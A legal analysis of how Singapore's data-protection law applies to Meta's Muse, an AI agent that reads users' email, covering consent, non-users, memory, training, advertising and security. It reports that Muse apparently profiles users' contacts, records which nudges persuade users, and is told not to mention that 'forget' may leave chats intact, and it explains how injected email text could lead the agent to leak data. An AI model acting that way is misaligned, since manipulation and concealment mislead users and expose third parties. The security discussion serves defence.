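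The employer then needs a ground for disclosing its clients' data to Meta. If the data goes abroad, the employer must also ensure that it gets comparable protection under section 26. The only contract with Meta may be the one Mei Ling accepted as a consumer. Without a written contract under which Meta processes the data for the employer, the employer can't safely treat Meta as its intermediary.

An employer that deliberately gives staff Muse is a system deployer, because staff use it under the employer's authority. The PDPC expects deployers to get enough information about a supplier's safeguards to make an overall assessment, and to review their own safeguards regularly, particularly when the system can act as an agent. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft also told deployers to educate users about what they should put into AI systems. For Muse, that training has to cover which accounts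 staff may connect, because the agent can fetch material that nobody typed in.

If the employer has banned such connections, an employee who makes one anyway may be personally liable. Under section 48D, an individual commits an offence by disclosing personal data that an organisation holds if they know the organisation hasn't authorised the disclosure, or are reckless about whether it has. The position is much less certain for an employee who connects a work calendar to plan a holiday when the employer has no policy on such connections. She may be acting for herself, but the employer still holds the clients' names in the calendar.

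Some of what Muse would find in a work inbox falls outside these rules. Section 4(5) excludes business contact information, such as a person's name, job title and work email address, unless the person gave it solely for personal purposes. Most of the Act therefore does not cover a client's email signature, but it does cover what she writes above it about having an operation.

### What the user has to agree to

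Meta's simplest ground for handling Mei Ling's own data is consent under section 13. Under section 14(1), her consent is valid only if Meta first told her its purposes and she agreed to them. Section 20(1) requires Meta to tell her those purposes on or before collecting the data. Google may also show her what kind of access an app wants, but "read your email" doesn't describe what Meta will do with the email.

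How specific Meta's notice has to be is a matter of judgment. Koh reports that users grant access so that Muse can carry out tasks and send reminders. A notice in those terms would cover opening the cousin's email when Mei Ling asks for a flight, but it would be a poorer description of an agent that reads her mail unprompted to find something to suggest. Meta's description of unprompted suggestions implies that Muse might do this with a connected inbox. If it does, a good notice would say so plainly.

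The PDPC requires an AI-specific notification when a company wants consent to train models on user data. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, for ordinary use of an AI product it supports companies that choose to give one but does not require it. Meta can therefore rely on a conventional notice for the flight search, as long as Mei Ling could tell from it what she was agreeing to.

Even with consent, section 18 requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Finding a date in an email to book a trip should easily meet this test. Going through ten years of emails to work out which of Mei Ling's relatives are ill, so that Muse can suggest gifts, might not, even if a broad phrase in the notice covered it.

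Section 14(2)(a) bars a company from making a product or service conditional on consent to more than is reasonable for providing it, and consent obtained this way is invalid under section 14(3). Going by Meta's description, Muse does fairly well on this kind of bundling, because people can use it without connecting Gmail, and those who do connect it can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any.

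*How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains that users can also give the agent specific messages without handing over the whole inbox. Mei Ling could send it only her cousin's email. This helps Meta on bundling, since users don't have to grant access to everything to get help with one message. It also makes it harder for Meta to argue that Muse needs the whole inbox for a task like hers. However, the test is what is reasonable for the service, and a user who wants Muse to find a message she can't remember has to let it search.

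Under section 16, Mei Ling can withdraw consent at any time by giving reasonable notice. Meta must tell her the likely consequences of withdrawing. Under section 16(4), it must also stop collecting, using and disclosing the data, unless the Act or another law lets it continue without consent. It doesn't have to delete everything immediately, because section 25 separately governs how long it may keep data.

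Disconnecting Gmail from inside Muse looks like withdrawing consent, at least for new emails. It is uncertain whether this also covers details Muse has already saved, because Meta offers separate controls for disconnecting a service and telling Muse to forget something, though a sensible user might think disconnecting does both. If Mei Ling instead removes Muse's access from her Google account, it is even less certain that she has withdrawn consent, because she hasn't told Meta anything. Google warns that people may need to contact the other company to have it delete data it already holds. To leave no doubt, she could disconnect in both places, tell Muse to forget what it learned from her email, and write to Meta withdrawing consent for both new emails and saved details.

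### People who never agreed to anything

Before Muse reached Singapore, Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed the agent's memory with information about friends, family and contacts, who have no way to opt out. The lack of an opt-out does not automatically breach the PDPA. People can withdraw consent, but this doesn't help them if Meta relies on a ground other than consent. The issue is therefore whether Meta has such a ground.

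Suppose Mei Ling's friend Arjun, who had hoped to join her in Japan, emails her, "I can't come to Tokyo in December. I start chemotherapy on the 14th." Weeks later, Mei Ling asks Muse to find the wedding dates and book her flight. Muse searches for "Tokyo" and "December", opens Arjun's email, finds nothing about a wedding and moves on to her cousin's message. Information about Arjun's illness has passed through a machine that Meta runs, although the task didn't require it.

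Meta might say that it never collected anything, and that Mei Ling read her own mail with a tool. The Act doesn't define "collect", so the argument is open. But Muse has to bring the text onto Meta's machine to process it, and section 11(2) makes an organisation responsible for personal data in its possession or under its control. If Meta did collect it, each of the following grounds needs testing. (Amendments that took effect in February 2021 rearranged the Act's exceptions, so schedule numbers in older commentary no longer match. Anyone citing a provision formally should check the current text on Singapore Statutes Online.)

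Section 14(4) lets someone consent for another person only if they are validly acting on that person's behalf. Arjun hasn't asked Mei Ling to make decisions about his medical information, so her tap on "connect" can't count as his consent.

**Deemed consent.** The Act sometimes treats people as having consented because of what they did. Section 15(1) does this when an individual voluntarily provides data to an organisation for a purpose and it is reasonable that he would do so. Arjun provided his news to Mei Ling, not to Meta, to explain why he wasn't coming. Section 15(2) extends consent from one organisation to another if the individual agreed to the disclosure between them, but Arjun accepted at most that email companies would deliver his message. The contractual necessity rules, in section 15(3) onwards, concern data that someone provides for a contract with an organisation, and Arjun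 made no such contract.

Deemed consent by notification, under section 15A, lets a company tell people what it intends to do, give them a reasonable period to opt out, and treat silence as agreement. The company must first assess whether the plan is likely to have an adverse effect on them, and it can't use this route if such an effect remains likely after it has taken precautions. Meta may well be able to notify Arjun through Facebook or WhatsApp, but it would have to do so before Muse opened his email, and it wouldn't normally know that he was in Mei Ling's inbox until Muse had looked. A general notice to all Meta users would miss people who use none of its services. Krištopaitytė reported in October that there is no way to opt out. If that is right, Meta isn't using section 15A.

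**Publicly available data.** Part 2 of the First Schedule lets organisations handle data without consent if it is generally available to the public. When data sits behind a login or paywall, the PDPC considers the barrier's purpose, who can still get in, how many steps it takes and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. According to the DSCI report, the PDPC's draft examples of data that could still be public included fee-based public registers and large forums that anyone can join. A private inbox doesn't qualify, because its login is meant to keep the public out and the public can't get past it. The exception might cover Arjun's illness if he had also announced it on an open blog, but Meta can't assume that the contents of millions of emails are also public elsewhere.

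**Legitimate interests.** Under paragraph 1 of Part 3 of the First Schedule, an organisation may proceed without consent if its own or someone else's legitimate interests outweigh any adverse effect on the individual. Mei Ling's interest in booking her flight counts here along with Meta's interest in providing the service. Meta would have to do several things before Muse read anything:

1. Identify the likely adverse effects on people such as Arjun, including exposure of their health, money troubles or relationships.
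2. Identify and put in place reasonable measures to remove those effects, make them less likely or reduce them.
3. Decide whether the legitimate interests outweigh whatever adverse effect is left.
4. Give those people reasonable access to information about what it does with their data.

Meta presumably couldn't do this separately for each email, so it would have to assess correspondents as a group. It has a decent case if Muse opens Arjun's message during a search, doesn't use it and keeps no copy. The effect on Arjun is slight if no person sees the text and Sentinel stops it from leaving the machine. Meta's case is weaker if Muse stores the diagnosis or an attacker can trick Muse into sending the email out. Meta doesn't appear to have published an assessment for Muse in Singapore. The Act doesn't require publication, so that alone isn't evidence of a breach, but Meta can't rely on this ground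 if it never made an assessment.

Part 3 of the First Schedule also contains a narrower exception that fits Muse well. It applies when an individual gives an organisation someone else's personal data so that the organisation can provide a service for the individual's own personal or domestic purposes. A florist relies on the same idea when a customer provides her mother's address. Mei Ling gave Muse access to her inbox, which contained Arjun's email, so that it could plan her trip. Unlike the general legitimate interests ground, this exception doesn't require a balancing assessment.

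A court could hold that the exception doesn't cover Arjun's diagnosis, because Mei Ling didn't "provide" it to enable anyone to book a flight. Unlike the florist's customer, who hands over one address that the florist needs, she handed over thousands of messages, most of which she had forgotten. The exception also covers only the service to her. It wouldn't cover Meta's use of Arjun's email to train a model, and whether it covers a lasting profile of him depends on how far that profile serves her rather than Meta. It wouldn't cover her work inbox either, because arranging client meetings isn't a personal or domestic purpose.

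If Meta is only Mei Ling's data intermediary for the search, it doesn't need any of these grounds, because section 4(2) removes the duty to have one. This outcome would suit Meta best, but it would be the worst one for Arjun. It requires that "another organisation" covers Mei Ling, which is unsettled, and that Meta does nothing with the email for its own purposes.

Meta's best ground for the search itself is the exception for personal services, with legitimate interests as a fallback if it has done the assessment. Both become harder to rely on the more Muse does with the email beyond looking for dates. Even where consent isn't required, section 18 limits Meta to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Opening Arjun's email while looking for a trip to Tokyo probably meets that standard, but telling ShopBack that Mei Ling's friend has cancer wouldn't.

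The argument for deemed consent is even weaker for the uncle mentioned in the cousin's email than for Arjun. Arjun chose to write to Mei Ling, but the uncle may not know that an email mentioned his surgery. The exceptions for personal services and legitimate interests don't depend on who wrote the message, and they apply to the uncle's data in much the same way.

### What a friend can ask Meta to do

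If Meta is an organisation, Arjun can ask it under section 21 what personal data about him it holds and how it has used or disclosed that data over the past year, and under section 22 to correct any mistakes. Meta might have to search the machines of every Muse user who knows him, and its reply could reveal that Mei Ling uses Muse and has let it read his email. The Act has exceptions for requests that would reveal another individual's data or impose an unreasonable burden, and Meta would probably rely on both.

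If Meta is only an intermediary, it has no duty to answer Arjun's request. Rahmat Lim & Partners note that it may pass the request to the organisation it works for, but here that would be Mei Ling, who has no duty to answer either. Arjun's quickest remedy is to ask her to have Muse forget what it read. He can also complain to the PDPC, which would have to decide whether Meta was acting for itself or for her.

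## Using inbox data for memory, AI training and advertising

Meta says that Muse stores details from the emails it reads to help the user later, and that Meta trains AI models on the emails' contents unless the user opts out. Meta could in principle also use the contents to target advertisements, but says it doesn't. The PDPA requires a separate justification for each of these three purposes. For example, Mei Ling's permission to look for wedding dates doesn't cover what Meta might later do with her cousin's email.

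### Meta's statements and default settings

The most detailed public description of the settings comes from the European Union, where Meta launched Muse on 7 December. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), the setting that lets Meta use people's interactions to improve its models is on by default. Turning it off also excludes earlier interactions, but only from future development. Meta told EU users that it does not train on interactions containing private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages.

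| Use | What Meta says | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Muse remembers what matters to the user, including what she shares about others | On | Tell Muse to "forget" specific things |
| AI training | Meta may use interactions to improve its models | On | In the EU: Settings → Data controls → Help improve our AI models |
| Advertising | Meta keeps conversations and the virtual machine's data from its ad systems | Off | No setting needed if Meta keeps its promise |

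Meta doesn't appear to have published any Singapore-specific wording on these points. In its US announcement, Meta mentioned an opt-out from training, which implies that training is on by default there too, but it didn't mention the exclusion for private messages. Meta has a Singapore version of a supplemental privacy policy (Meta, 2026), but it took effect on 5 March, six months before Muse launched anywhere, and covers Meta accounts and products such as virtual-reality headsets. The European terms may not apply in Singapore, so a user there would need to check her own app and its privacy notice for the opt-out switch and the exclusion.

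Meta's general privacy policy may also be relevant. *Agentic AI Capabilities Disclosure* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the policy's July update covers AI features that "perform actions". The policy lists messages that "you or others exchange with these features" among the data Meta collects. These features could include Muse, but the wording fits Arjun's email badly because he exchanged messages with Mei Ling, not an AI feature.

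### Persistent memory and the profiles it builds

Muse's memory consists at least partly of text files that the agent writes and later reads. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reviewed the agent's internal instructions three weeks before the Singapore launch. It found that Muse updates files every hour on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who have never used Muse. The files cover how people met, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. Muse also analyses the day's conversations each night.

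Muse infers some of this material. Its instructions tell it to work out goals the user has "not said out loud" and to note which prompts work on that user. One example in the instructions is a note that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 pm. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said that Muse remembers information, including about other people, to be a helpful assistant.

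So Muse could have a file on Arjun even though it opened his email by accident while searching for information about a wedding. The file might include what he wrote in the email, that he is having chemotherapy and had hoped to go to Tokyo. It might also include an inference that he and Mei Ling have grown apart. All of this is personal data if Meta can identify him, whether or not it is true. The joint advisory warned in general terms about profiles of contacts, and the TIME report shows what one can contain.

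Meta can rely on Mei Ling's consent for the file about her, provided it told her enough about it. The statement "Muse remembers what matters to you" probably covers her seat preference and her friends' allergies, but it barely describes a record, updated hourly, of her relationships and when she is easiest to persuade. Meta could strengthen its case for consent by describing the files in one plain sentence when people register.

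Arjun hasn't consented, so Meta needs an exception to keep a profile of him. Under the exception for personal services, a note that he can't eat peanuts is easy to justify because it helps Mei Ling plan a dinner, and a note that he is ill might stop Muse from suggesting that she invite him on a hike. A running assessment of his disputes with other friends, which she didn't ask for, is harder to justify. If Meta relies on legitimate interests instead, it has to count the profile itself as an adverse effect on him.

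The instructions TIME reviewed came from the American version, and Meta may have changed them since. Users in Singapore can check the instructions in their version, because Meta lets people browse and export Muse's files. Few companies show customers this much of the data they hold on them, though TIME doubted that most users know the files exist.

### Accuracy and retention

Section 23 of the PDPA requires an organisation to make a reasonable effort to keep personal data accurate and complete if it is likely to use the data to make a decision that affects the person or to disclose the data to another organisation. The disclosure condition clearly applies when Muse sends a passport number to an airline. It is less certain that the decision condition applies to memory. If Muse wrongly records that Arjun has moved to London and leaves him off a guest list, the error affects him, but Meta could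 say that Mei Ling made the decision when she approved the list.

Under section 25, an organisation must stop keeping documents containing personal data, or remove whatever links the data to individuals, once keeping the data no longer serves the purpose for which the organisation collected it and is no longer necessary for legal or business reasons. The Act sets no fixed time limit. The wedding dates arguably stop serving their purpose when Mei Ling flies home, although her receipts may still serve theirs. Arjun's diagnosis never served a purpose in the flight search, so to justify keeping it, Meta would have to rely on Muse's general purpose of helping Mei Ling.

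Section 25's limit on retention would mean little if Meta could keep everything because Muse might need it one day. A sensible design would delete details that nobody has used for a set period unless the user asks Muse to keep them. Meta doesn't appear to have said publicly whether Muse's memories expire.

Rajah & Tann Asia report that when model providers keep data to develop future models, the PDPC also expects them to make a retention policy available, explain in it why they need longer retention periods, and regularly review whether they still need the data.

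### The AI-specific notification

Unlike memory, training changes the model. A company uses large amounts of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If Meta trained Muse Spark on Mei Ling's conversations, those conversations could influence its answers to other users.

Under the PDPC's Generative AI Guidelines, a company can't rely on consent for large-scale training or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) if it told people only of a general purpose such as "new product development", Baker McKenzie reports. A customer might take that phrase to mean a redesigned app. The company must instead give an AI-specific notification, which states expressly that it will use personal data to develop AI models.

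Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, gave the example of a customer service team that wants to fine-tune a model on recorded calls containing names, addresses and billing details. Organisations that do this "should say so plainly", she said, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI*. A caller told that calls are recorded "for quality purposes" would have no reason to expect the company to train a model on them.

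Companies can choose where to put the notice. Baker McKenzie lists privacy policies, terms of service, in-product messages and central resource pages as options. A company can display the main points prominently and link to the rest, and one notice can cover several models. The PDPC encourages companies to include the four items in the table below, but it clarified that it doesn't require a list or a standard template as long as the notice enables meaningful consent.

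That clarification resulted from a public consultation held from 2 June to 1 July 2026. Forty organisations responded, including Meta, Google, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines. According to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?*, respondents asked for more examples of digital barriers, such as paywalls, and the PDPC added some. Meta's submission doesn't appear to be public, so it isn't known whether it asked for looser rules on notices. The place to check is the PDPC's page, *Public Consultation on the Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026).

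In one public submission, BSA (2026), a software trade association, asked for a risk-based approach to consent and notices. It also asked the PDPC to judge access and correction duties by what is technically feasible, without prescribing methods. The final Guidelines come fairly close to the second request, though BSA's submission may not be the reason.

### How Meta's wording compares

The table is based on Meta's public statements, including its general page on AI training data and the EU terms that GeekRadar reported. It shows what to look for in the notice Meta gives people in Singapore, which is the one that matters.

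| The PDPC encourages a notice to give | Meta's public wording | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The functions of the model that need the data | Models that "understand and generate language, audio, images, and video" | Partial: nothing about acting in people's accounts |
| The types of personal data | "People's interactions" with its AI features; in the EU, no private messages | Partial: unclear whether memory files and calendar entries count as interactions |
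| How the data will train the model | To "develop and improve" AI | Weak: gives the aim and not the method |
| How to decline or withdraw | A named switch and the steps to reach it | Good, if the Singapore app has it |

Meta mentions AI models by name, so it passes the basic test that the phrase "new product development" fails. The gaps are not in themselves a breach, because the PDPC only encourages the four items, and only as far as practicable. The second gap matters most for an agent. An "interaction" with a chatbot is what the user typed and the reply, but with Muse it could also include every document the agent opened along the way.

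Meta also turns the switch on by default, so it would be relying on people's failure to turn it off as consent. The PDPC says in its general guidelines on the PDPA that failing to opt out can be consent, depending on the circumstances. Meta has a reasonable case if Mei Ling saw a clear statement about training when she registered and carried on, but a poor one if the only mention was in a settings menu she never opened, because then Meta hadn't told her the purpose.

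Meta does better on the rule against bundling consent with a service, because users who turn the switch off can apparently keep using Muse.

### Training on other people's messages

Arjun doesn't see the notice in Mei Ling's app, however good it is. She can't consent to AI training on his behalf, just as she can't consent to the search.

Meta's exclusion of private messages would solve most of this problem if it applied in Singapore, but the exact wording matters. In an objection form that predates Muse, Meta said it didn't train on private messages unless someone in the chat chose to share them with its AIs. Connecting an inbox to Muse could count as sharing under that wording. As GeekRadar reported it, the EU promise expressly mentions emails and has no such exception.

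Even the EU wording leaves some cases open. Mei Ling might type, "Arjun starts chemo on the 14th, what should I send him?" Her question contains no email but reveals as much as his did. Muse might also bring up his illness from a memory file weeks after reading about it. Meta hasn't said publicly whether it would exclude either conversation. If it doesn't exclude them, it needs a ground other than Arjun's consent for using his data.

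The business improvement exception is the obvious alternative. It appears in Part 5 of the First Schedule and in Division 2 of Part 2 of the Second Schedule, and it lets an organisation use personal data without consent to improve its products or develop new ones. It has two main conditions:

- The organisation can't reasonably achieve the purpose without data that identifies individuals.
- A reasonable person would consider the use appropriate in the circumstances.

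The PDPC discussed this exception for AI in its *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation* (2024), but those guidelines don't cover generative AI, as Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data* (2024) noted. The 2026 Guidelines do. According to Baker McKenzie, a company should first consider whether deemed consent or an exception, including this one, applies, and it must give an AI-specific notification only if it relies on consent. Meta can therefore use the exception in principle, and its opt-out switch doesn't prove that it has chosen to rely on consent.

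Applying it to Arjun's email is much harder. Meta would have to explain why Muse Spark needs to learn from a message that identifies a cancer patient when Meta could remove the identifying details first or use other text. Meta could reply that a model can't learn to handle real inboxes from sanitised examples and that removing every identifying detail from millions of emails isn't practical. That might justify some uses, such as a small, tightly controlled test set, but few people are likely to accept this argument for training a commercial model on a friend's diagnosis.

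If one Meta company runs Muse and another trains the model, the version of the exception for related companies applies. It covers only those companies' customers and prospective customers, so a user's friend who uses none of Meta's products wouldn't qualify. The separate research exception isn't much help either, since it requires a clear public benefit.

### Lessons shared between agents

TIME also found that Muse's instructions refer to agents on different virtual machines teaching each other "through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive. This use fits neither memory nor ordinary training. Under the instructions, each agent must first remove names and other identifying information. Meta told the magazine that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and doesn't pass them directly from one machine to another.

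The PDPA doesn't cover the lessons if they are anonymous, but removing names may not be enough to make them so. "A user whose friend began chemotherapy on 14 December, just before a family wedding in Tokyo, ignored reminders that week" names nobody, but the user's friends would recognise both people. "Users ignore reminders when a friend is ill" doesn't identify anyone. Since an AI model removes the identifying details, someone would need to check a sample of the results to know how often it leaves too much in.

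It is unclear whether the training switch stops this sharing. A lesson written into instructions can change what Muse does without changing the model's parameters, so Meta could treat it as product improvement that the switch doesn't cover. A user who turns off "Help improve our AI models" would probably expect the sharing to stop.

### Advertising

Meta's promise on advertising is stricter for Muse than for its other AI products. Under a change to its general policy, Meta uses people's interactions with its AI services to target ads on its social media platforms, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. So Mei Ling may see hotel ads after asking Meta's ordinary chatbot about Tokyo hotels, but she shouldn't after asking Muse.

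Until the confidential version arrives, this promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system", according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, and Meta could revoke it. Singapore law makes it harder to revoke the promise for data Meta already holds. Section 20(1)(b) requires an organisation to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it, and Meta would then need consent or an exception. If Meta used old inbox data for advertising without telling users, it would probably breach the consent duty as well as its promise.

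The promise covers conversations and data on the virtual machine, but users could easily miss that it doesn't cover what a shop tells Meta after a sale. Suppose Muse buys Mei Ling a suitcase from a shop that reports its customers' purchases to Meta. Meta already uses such data to target ads, so she could see luggage ads even if Muse shared nothing with the advertising system. Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses* reports that Meta is also starting to use the data to personalize feeds and AI responses in most countries. Mei Ling can limit this by turning off "Activity from other businesses" in Meta's Accounts Center.

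### Access, correction and the limits of deletion

The PDPA gives people rights to access and correct their data, but no general right to have it deleted. Someone who wants data erased has to withdraw consent and rely on the organisation's duty to limit retention.

Under section 22, an organisation that corrects an error must also send the correction to other organisations that received the data in the previous year, unless they don't need it. If it refuses to make a correction on reasonable grounds, it must note the requested correction alongside the data. It doesn't have to change an opinion. A wrong date for Arjun's treatment is an error of fact, but Meta could argue that "Arjun and Mei Ling have grown apart" is an opinion. No Singapore decision appears to settle whether software can hold an opinion for this purpose.

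Memory files are easy to correct because someone can open a file and change a line. A trained model is harder to correct because whatever it learned about Arjun from one email is spread across parameters that also encode everything else. Retraining a large model without that email is slow and expensive.

The PDPC accepts this difficulty up to a point. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) explains that organisations still have access and correction duties despite technical obstacles, but can judge requests case by case and comply where reasonable. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the PDPC expects organisations to remove the personal data from training datasets before the next training run, and to adopt methods for removing inaccurate data from models as those methods mature. In the meantime, they can use output filters, which block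 certain text from reaching users. A filter might stop Muse Spark from telling a stranger about Arjun's illness, but the trace of it would remain in the model.

Turning off the training switch likewise excludes earlier interactions only from future development. Turning it off in January wouldn't undo a training run that finished in December, so someone who objects to training is better off turning it off before connecting an inbox.

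### How to see, correct or delete the data

Disconnecting Gmail ends Muse's access to new messages through that Connector. It isn't known to erase memory files, saved conversations or anything Meta has already used in training, and it can't retrieve data that Muse has already sent to ShopBack or an airline. Asking Muse to forget something may not delete the chat message that mentioned it. According to TIME, Muse is instructed not to point this out.

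A user who wants a thorough clean-up could take these steps in order:

1. **Turn off model training**, so that nothing further goes into future datasets while she works through the rest.
2. **Export Muse's files and keep a dated copy.** She may need it to show what Meta held. The copy will contain other people's private information too, so she should store it carefully.
3. **Search the files** for her own name and for relatives, friends and sensitive subjects such as health and money.
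4. **Correct or forget.** She can tell Muse what is wrong or what to drop, then open the files again the next day, because the hourly and nightly updates could recreate an entry from an old message.
5. **Delete the original chats** that contain the details, using the separate control for saved conversations.
6. **Disconnect the account**, both in Muse and in the connected service's own settings.
7. **Write to Meta's data protection officer**, whose contact details the PDPA requires it to publish. She can ask what data Meta holds outside the virtual machine and how it has used it over the past year, request corrections, and withdraw consent for memory and training. If Meta can't answer within 30 days, it must tell her by then when it will. It may charge a reasonable fee for access but not for correction.
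8. **Ask the PDPC to review the response** under section 48H if Meta refuses access or correction, takes unreasonably long or charges too much.

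## Keeping the data secure, reporting breaches and facing penalties

Meta has to protect the personal data that Muse holds even if Meta is only the user's data intermediary, because section 24 of the PDPA applies to intermediaries too. The section requires reasonable security, so a successful attack on Muse wouldn't by itself mean Meta had broken the law. If Meta is a full organisation rather than an intermediary, it must also report serious data breaches to the PDPC within three days of assessing them. The maximum fine for a large company is 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, though recent fines have been far smaller.

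### The protection duty

Section 24 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* requires an organisation to make "reasonable security arrangements" to protect personal data in its possession or under its control from unauthorised access, collection, use, disclosure, copying, modification or disposal. Modification and disposal matter more for an agent than for most products. If Muse deletes the wrong folder in Mei Ling's Gmail, she loses data even though nobody has stolen it. Meta might argue that the folder was in Google's possession. The PDPC could answer that Meta has some control over the folder because its software can delete it.

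Under the PDPC's Generative AI Guidelines, Rajah & Tann Asia report, a company that builds AI systems for others should periodically review whether it needs more security. It should also give its customers information such as test results and its procedures for incidents and breaches. The company that deploys the system must assign responsibility for each new source of data. Meta appears to both build and deploy Muse, so no business customer will ask it for test results, and Mei Ling is unlikely to.

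The risk from the activity record is easier to underestimate than the risk from prompts or outputs. If Mei Ling deletes Arjun's email, the record may still show that Muse opened a message about his chemotherapy. Meta needs the record to investigate incidents, but it could limit who can read it and leave out the contents of messages.

Muse also changes often enough to need the regular reviews that the PDPC expects for agents. Each new Connector gives the agent another place to send data, and a pre-launch security review might not have covered the Agoda Connector, which arrived two days after launch.

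### Why prompt injection threatens an email agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email all as text. Developers can label where each piece of text comes from and train the model to obey only the user, but this doesn't always work.

Muse is a better target than a chatbot because it combines the three things an attacker needs to steal data: a way in, something worth taking and a way out. Anyone who knows Mei Ling's email address can put text in front of Muse without her doing anything. The same inbox holds her bank statements and what her friends have told her in confidence, and Muse can send email and fill in web forms. Removing any one of the three defeats the attempt.

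A read-only setting for Gmail stops Muse from sending private details through that account, but Muse can still send them to someone else through a web form or a flight search. Meta relies on Sentinel to check outgoing data and on the user to approve each email. Both should stop some attacks, but approval helps only if Mei Ling reads the address and the contents before she taps "yes", and Sentinel may be less likely to detect an attack that stays within a permission she has already given.

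According to DSCI, the PDPC's draft Guidelines named prompt injection as an example of the evolving risks that system providers should protect against, so Meta could not claim it had no warning of this risk.

### What "reasonable" means when no defence is complete

Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the penalties the PDPC announced in January 2026 reflect its expectation that security should be proportionate to a company's risk profile, particularly if the company handles large volumes of personal data. A service that can read whole inboxes would rank near the top for risk. The PDPC does not read section 24 as demanding perfect security, which would prevent any company from lawfully offering an agent that reads email, because nobody has found a technique that stops every prompt injection.

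The PDPC has little experience of breaches involving AI. The first one reported to it happened in April 2026 at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company. An employee asked an AI tool to write a program that would send a mass email in batches, but didn't tell it to stop recipients from seeing each other's addresses. Chee (2026) reports in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* that the program exposed more than 95,000 addresses. The PDPC said the problem lay in the employee's prompt and the tool hadn't malfunctioned.

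Meta might cite the Bee Cheng Hiang case if a vague request from Mei Ling led Muse to leak something, but the comparison would be weak. Bee Cheng Hiang was responsible for a prompt that its own employee wrote, whereas Mei Ling is Meta's customer, and a consumer product has to handle vague requests.

In 2023 the PDPC fined E-Commerce Enablers, the company behind ShopBack, S$74,400 after an intruder used a leaked key to get into its cloud storage. The PDPC rejected the company's description of the incident as a "one-off case of human error", according to Drew Network Asia's *Personal Data Protection Commission imposes S$74,400 fine* (2023). The regulator said a company can't rely solely on employees doing their jobs to keep data secure. The same reasoning applies to a language model. If Meta only told Muse to ignore commands in emails, it would be relying on the model to follow that instruction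 every time. Meta needs a second safeguard, such as Sentinel or a fixed limit on where Muse can send data.

Companies also have to keep checking their own and their vendors' security. In a 2023 case against Fullerton Healthcare and one of its vendors, the PDPC stressed periodic security reviews and reasonable oversight of vendors, Global Compliance News (2023) reports. In November 2026 the law firm Rajah & Tann was fined S$247,000 over a breach in which someone stole the data of more than 100,000 people. (The firm belongs to the network that published the summary of the Guidelines cited above.) Its cybersecurity staff had dismissed warnings, according to The Star's *Top Singapore law firm fined S$247,000 for data breach* (2026). Meta would be in a similar position if a researcher showed it a working attack on Muse and it did nothing.

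Two cases involving email accounts ended without a fine:

- At Jet Aviation, attackers intercepted the tokens that keep a user logged in, which got them past multifactor authentication and into five accounts, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore: PDPC undertakings in February 2025* describes.
- At TJ Assurance Partners, an intruder controlled one mailbox for about an hour and used it to send phishing emails to the firm's clients, according to PDPC's *Undertaking by TJ Assurance Partners PAC*.

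The PDPC accepted a written undertaking from each company. An attack on Muse could have similar effects, because Meta stores what is needed to access users' accounts and an attacker could trick the agent into writing to a user's contacts. But the attack could affect many more mailboxes, so Meta shouldn't count on the PDPC accepting an undertaking from it too.

A critic could argue that because Meta knows the problem is unsolved, it is unreasonable to let an agent both read emails from strangers and send data out. Meta could reply that email has always carried phishing, and that a company doesn't break the law by running an email system that an employee might misuse. Meta has the stronger argument where a user chose those permissions after a clear warning, but the critic would have the stronger one if Muse came with broad permissions already switched on.

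The standard is also rising. *Why data breaches are surging in Singapore* (Tham, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Mandiant that attackers now exploit software flaws an average of seven days before anyone discloses or fixes them, so prompt patching alone is not enough. Among the victims of this autumn's attacks was Amadeus, a technology supplier that held passenger records for Singapore Airlines, which is one of Muse's partners. *No clear link between recent data breaches* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 13 November the PDPC advised organisations to patch regularly, protect credentials, and encrypt sensitive data or store it offline. Muse can't search an offline inbox, so Meta has to depend more heavily on encryption and access controls.

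### Sending data abroad

Section 26 bars an organisation from transferring personal data out of Singapore unless it ensures a comparable standard of protection. OECD (2026) notes that companies that meet the conditions may use international cloud providers, including for AI work.

PDPC's *Personal Data Protection Regulations 2021* (2021) contain those conditions. The sender must first make sure that the recipient has a legal obligation to protect the data to a comparable standard. That obligation can come from:

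- a law that applies to the recipient
- a contract that specifies the countries the data may go to
- binding corporate rules, if the two companies belong to the same group
- certification under the Asia-Pacific or Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (the Regulations have recognised the Global version since March 2026)

A company can also rely on the individual's consent, but only if it first gives her a reasonable written summary of how well the other country's arrangements will protect the data. The company can't make that consent a condition of the service unless it reasonably needs the transfer to provide the service. Mei Ling could consent to the transfer of her own data, but her inbox also contains other people's data, and Meta would need another basis for transferring that.

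How much this rule protects a Muse user depends on which Meta company she deals with and where it keeps her virtual machine. If a Meta company in Singapore collects her data and passes it to its parent in the United States, the parent is a recipient, and a contract or corporate rules would have to cover the transfer.

If the American company deals with Mei Ling directly and runs her machine in its own data centre, there is no second company to put under an obligation, because the Regulations don't count the transferring organisation as a recipient. If Muse fetches her email from a Google server abroad, that step may not take the email out of Singapore. Section 26 would then add little. Section 24 would still require Meta to protect the data, because it covers whatever an organisation possesses or controls and doesn't mention location.

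### When Meta has to report a breach

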